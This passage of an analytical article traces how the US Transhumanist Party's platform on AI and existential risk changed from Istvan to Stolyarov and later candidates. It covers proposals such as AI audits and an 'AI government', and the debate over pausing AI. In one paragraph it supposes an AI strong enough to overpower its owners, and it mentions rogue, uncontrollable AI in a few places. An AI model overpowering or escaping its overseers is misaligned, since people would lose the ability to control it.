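Both critics also thought the Bill endorsed euthanasia. Smith inferred this from the right to "ending involuntary suffering", and Cook described a right to end one's life. In *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, Stolyarov replied that the phrase had nothing to do with euthanasia and referred to the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering itself for all who want this. The wording supports Stolyarov, since the phrase appears beside the right to an indefinite lifespan and describes something to achieve "via science and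 technology". However, it does not exclude assisted dying, and a member who favoured that could appeal to the Bill's emphasis on individual decisions.

Cook also wondered why transhumanists, who hope to become like the Greek gods, should need a bill of rights. He thought ordinary people would need one to protect them from transhumanists. Whether an AI would need the Bill depends on how powerful it is. A lucid AI on a company's server would need protection because its owners would control it. If an AI were strong enough to overpower its owners, it would not need the Bill, and people would have to rely on it to honour its duty under Article 4. No court could enforce that duty. As the engineer Karl Stephan observed in MercatorNet's *The transhumanist bill of goods*, the document is aspirational and not legally binding.

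## How have the party's positions changed since 2014?

When Istvan launched the party in October 2014, he wanted the country to prepare for existential risks and to guard against abuses of nanotechnology, synthetic viruses and AI. The party has never withdrawn that concern. The main change under Stolyarov has been in who the party thinks should deal with the danger.

### From government policy to protective technology

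In the third point of his campaign platform, Istvan asked for "stronger government awareness and policies to protect against existential risk". He listed AI first among his examples, which also included climate change and nuclear disaster. He proposed no agency, budget or law for this, and his fourth point called for a smaller and cheaper government. His most concrete safeguard was space travel, which Article 5 of his Bill of Rights called on all governments to fund in case Earth became uninhabitable. A Mars colony would help humanity survive an asteroid, but it would offer much less protection from a hostile AI system that could follow people there.

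In February 2016 a rival transhumanist organisation, the Transhuman National Committee (not to be confused with Istvan's almost identically named company), adopted its own platform with a plank on reducing existential risk.

Stolyarov had founded the Nevada party in August 2015, with a platform that closely parallels Istvan's. Both put a pro-science culture second, morphological freedom sixth, the drug war eighth, prisons tenth, a basic income twelfth and space thirteenth. But in third place, where Istvan has existential risk, the Nevada Transhumanist Party has the freedom to do research. The difference may not be deliberate, because the surviving copy of Istvan's list dates from November 2016 and Stolyarov may have worked from an earlier one. He added the section on weapons and pathogens that October, but the Nevada party had no general plank on existential risk for almost three years.

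After the 2016 election, the national party returned existential risk to third place. Its three Core Ideals match the first three points of Istvan's platform, in the same order. But Istvan had asked for government policies, while the third ideal relies on "science, technology, and rational discourse". The Core Ideals also omit his list of hazards, which began with AI.

Stolyarov did not write a Nevada plank on existential risk until June 2018. He opened it with "every reasonable precaution", a phrase from Article 4 of Istvan's Bill of Rights. The Bill goes straight on to "rogue artificial intelligence", but Stolyarov went on to discuss natural dangers and the value of protective technologies, without mentioning AI.

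The emphasis moved from government action to invention, but the two positions are compatible. A government could follow Istvan's third point by paying for protective technology, and the national platform favours more funding for research on reducing existential risk. The difference matters when protection requires a rule, such as a law making companies test AI systems before release. That law would be a government policy of the kind Istvan asked for, but not a protective technology. A member could support it under either wording, though the later one encourages it less.

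Stolyarov also set aside his preference for private invention in an emergency. In August 2020 the Nevada party asked for $100 billion for a COVID-19 vaccine, another $100 billion every year for research on ageing, a basic income of at least $1,000 a month during the outbreak, and an end to federal caps on research spending. The new planks omit the older condition that the military budget must shrink by more than disease research grows. If Stolyarov came to see AI as a comparable emergency, his record suggests that he would accept a large role for government.

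### Dating the planks

Stolyarov marked each amendment to the Nevada text, so its changes are easy to date. He added 24 sections on 18 June 2018, including those on existential risk and on redistricting by AI. On 7 August 2020, he added the section on autonomous weapons and one that favours using robots and automated systems to help COVID-19 patients and keep factories running with fewer people.

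The dates for the national platform are less exact. It included AI-assisted redistricting by 13 February 2019, when Stolyarov presented that position to a student group at the University of Nevada, Reno. In the same talk he covered two other national positions, on limiting bills to a single subject and on giving legislators enough time to consider amendments. He had added all three to the Nevada platform in June 2018. He probably copied them from the national platform, since national members had already adopted 82 planks by the end of 2017. The plank on intolerant doctrines had gone from the Nevada platform to the national one.

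National members have added to the platform since then. The plank on artificial wombs, which was in place by the 2024 election, is number 84, so members must have adopted it after 2017 if that year's planks run from 1 to 82. In the Nevada platform, the section on artificial wombs comes directly after the one on autonomous weapons. If the national platform follows the same order, the ban on autonomous weapons is number 83 and is also a later addition, though this is only an inference from the numbering.

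In 2024 the party was preparing its ninth platform vote, which implies at least two votes since the six held in 2017. Before each vote, the party holds an "exposure period" when members can comment on proposals. One proposal that year would have exempted necessities from the party's preferred sales tax. Stolyarov had already put the exemption into the Nevada platform on 26 July. The national party then endorsed a ballot question on tax-free nappies, partly because nobody had opposed the exemption during the exposure period. This does little harm on a minor tax question, but the same practice on AI would let the leadership take a public position before members had voted on it, as long as nobody objected during the exposure period.

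About seven years after Stolyarov took over, *Against Hypocrisy* pointed out that members could also vote again on old planks "to accommodate the present time". The AI planks are a good case for this. Members adopted most of the platform in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, when a general endorsement of AI committed them to much less than it does now. Without a new vote, nobody can tell whether today's members would attach conditions to that endorsement.

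### What the candidates wanted

The party's presidential nominees have had their own programmes, which are not party policy unless members vote for them. Johannon Ben Zion won the 2019 primary against eight other candidates but left the party in June 2020 to seek the Reform Party's nomination, saying that his techno-progressivism was incompatible with the party. Techno-progressives want democratic governments to guide new technologies and spread their benefits widely, whereas libertarian transhumanists want government not to interfere. Both camps generally agree that the law should not hold back technical progress, so the break seems to have been more about the role of government than the dangers of AI. In August 2020, Stolyarov issued the Nevada party's expensive pandemic planks.

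Charlie Kam replaced Ben Zion, and press coverage of Kam's campaign was about reversing ageing. AI became a central campaign theme only with Tom Ross, who won the May 2023 primary with 62 per cent of the vote. One of his three main programmes was the "Artisanal Intelligence Initiative". According to *2024 Election Twist* (Alicea, 2024), a promotional article on a book blog, it covered AI rights, "digital defense", AI tutors, better cybersecurity, the use of AI against human trafficking, and openness about political money. Ross also proposed programmes to help people who lose their jobs to automation find new work, and wanted companies to prioritise ethics when developing and deploying AI.

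Most of the list covers uses for AI or help with familiar problems such as crime and unemployment. It has no specific measure against an AI system that its developers cannot control, which is the danger that Istvan, the party's founder, meant by rogue AI. Ross was closer to Istvan on jobs. Istvan had expected robots and software to take most jobs within 25 to 30 years, and he wanted to respond with a basic income and the gradual abolition of individual taxes. Unemployment was still a theme in January 2024, when the party held an online discussion of a book on the "Economic Singularity", a possible wave of job losses caused by technology.

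Ross's most distinctive proposal was for "Dark Audits", in which an independent AI system would audit federal officials and the sources of their money, according to his remarks reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog in August 2024. Istvan's platform had already demanded real-time public surveillance of government, and AI would make this more practical because software can compare millions of payments and votes. But a donation followed by a favourable vote does not prove bribery, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. Officials would need a way to challenge the system's findings, and someone would have to audit its supplier.

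Early in the campaign, Ross appointed an AI campaign manager to show his commitment to "AI governance", a phrase that can mean controlling AI or using AI to govern. The appointment is evidence of his enthusiasm for using AI to govern, but it has little to do with controlling AI. He and his running mate, Daniel Twedt, came closer to that subject in July 2024. *U.S. Transhumanist Party Candidates Tom Ross and Daniel Twedt Respond* (Ross, Twedt and colleagues, 2024), a two-hour session, includes almost four minutes on the best way for AI to "mature".

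Inessa Lee, the vice chair of the California party, went further than Ross. Alicea reported that after the Trump–Biden debate of June 2024, Lee called for an "AI government", arguing that AI would be impartial and would know how to stop inflation. Central banks already know how to reduce inflation, mainly by raising interest rates, but impartiality doesn't settle the harder question of how much unemployment and how many unaffordable mortgages to accept in return. Lee was speaking for a state party, though the idea was not new to the movement. Istvan's calendar lists a discussion of robot presidents on the Canadian broadcaster CBC in March 2016.

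An AI government would also fit badly with other things the party has said. After YouTube blocked one of its videos in 2021, the party complained that software had probably both made the decision and rejected the appeal, and it condemned "unintelligent and unaccountable algorithms". Making a system more intelligent would not make it accountable. The Nevada party's weapons plank is stricter, because it requires a human decision every time a weapon kills. It would be strange to require this for a single drone but let an AI system run the government that commands it.

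### Pauses, regulation and superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither the party nor Stolyarov appears to have taken a public position on these proposals, or on laws to regulate the companies that develop advanced AI.

The party sometimes chooses to stay neutral. In its 2024 ballot recommendations, it took no position on abortion, explaining that its members disagree deeply about it. It also took no position on the oversight of Nevada's universities, which it considered outside transhumanist politics. Members may well disagree about an AI pause too, but the party has not declared itself neutral on one, and it would have difficulty arguing that AI is outside transhumanist politics.

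The closest thing to an update is *Overcoming Polarization Through Transhumanism* (Stolyarov, 2024), a set of conference slides from September 2024. The slides list AI third among 14 areas of progress and reducing existential risks last among five common goals. The catastrophes Stolyarov warned about were civil war in America and a nuclear world war. He also wanted to use generative AI to help train activists, "while remaining wary of the technologies' limitations". His concern was that the tools may not work well enough, which differs from the fear behind a pause that AI may soon become too capable.

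The slides are consistent with Stolyarov's 2022 essay on Ukraine, in which he predicted that if humanity survived that year without a nuclear war, it would never again face as much danger from man-made causes. He expected existential risk to fall "with each peaceful year". Anyone who thinks AI systems are becoming harder to control would expect it to rise, because companies build stronger systems in peaceful years too.

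Transhumanists are divided on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a transhumanist who has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI because he expects it to kill everyone. Unlike people who would ban superhuman AI for ever to keep humanity as it is, he does not object to a future of enhanced people and friendly machines, but he thinks rushing would destroy any chance of one. On the other side, transhumanists such as Max More, with his "proactionary principle", stress the harm of holding innovation back. They think a long delay means that many people who might have lived will die of ageing.

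In August 2017, More joined Stolyarov and Istvan on a panel that discussed AI and the sources of existential risk. Stolyarov's writings put him closer to More than to Yudkowsky, and the party's general support for emerging technologies suggests that it leans the same way, although its members have not voted on the dispute. Istvan's position has become less clear. In ForkLog's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that the rapid advance of AI raises doubts about whether people can achieve immortality. His argument gives even members who care only about life extension a reason to worry about AI.
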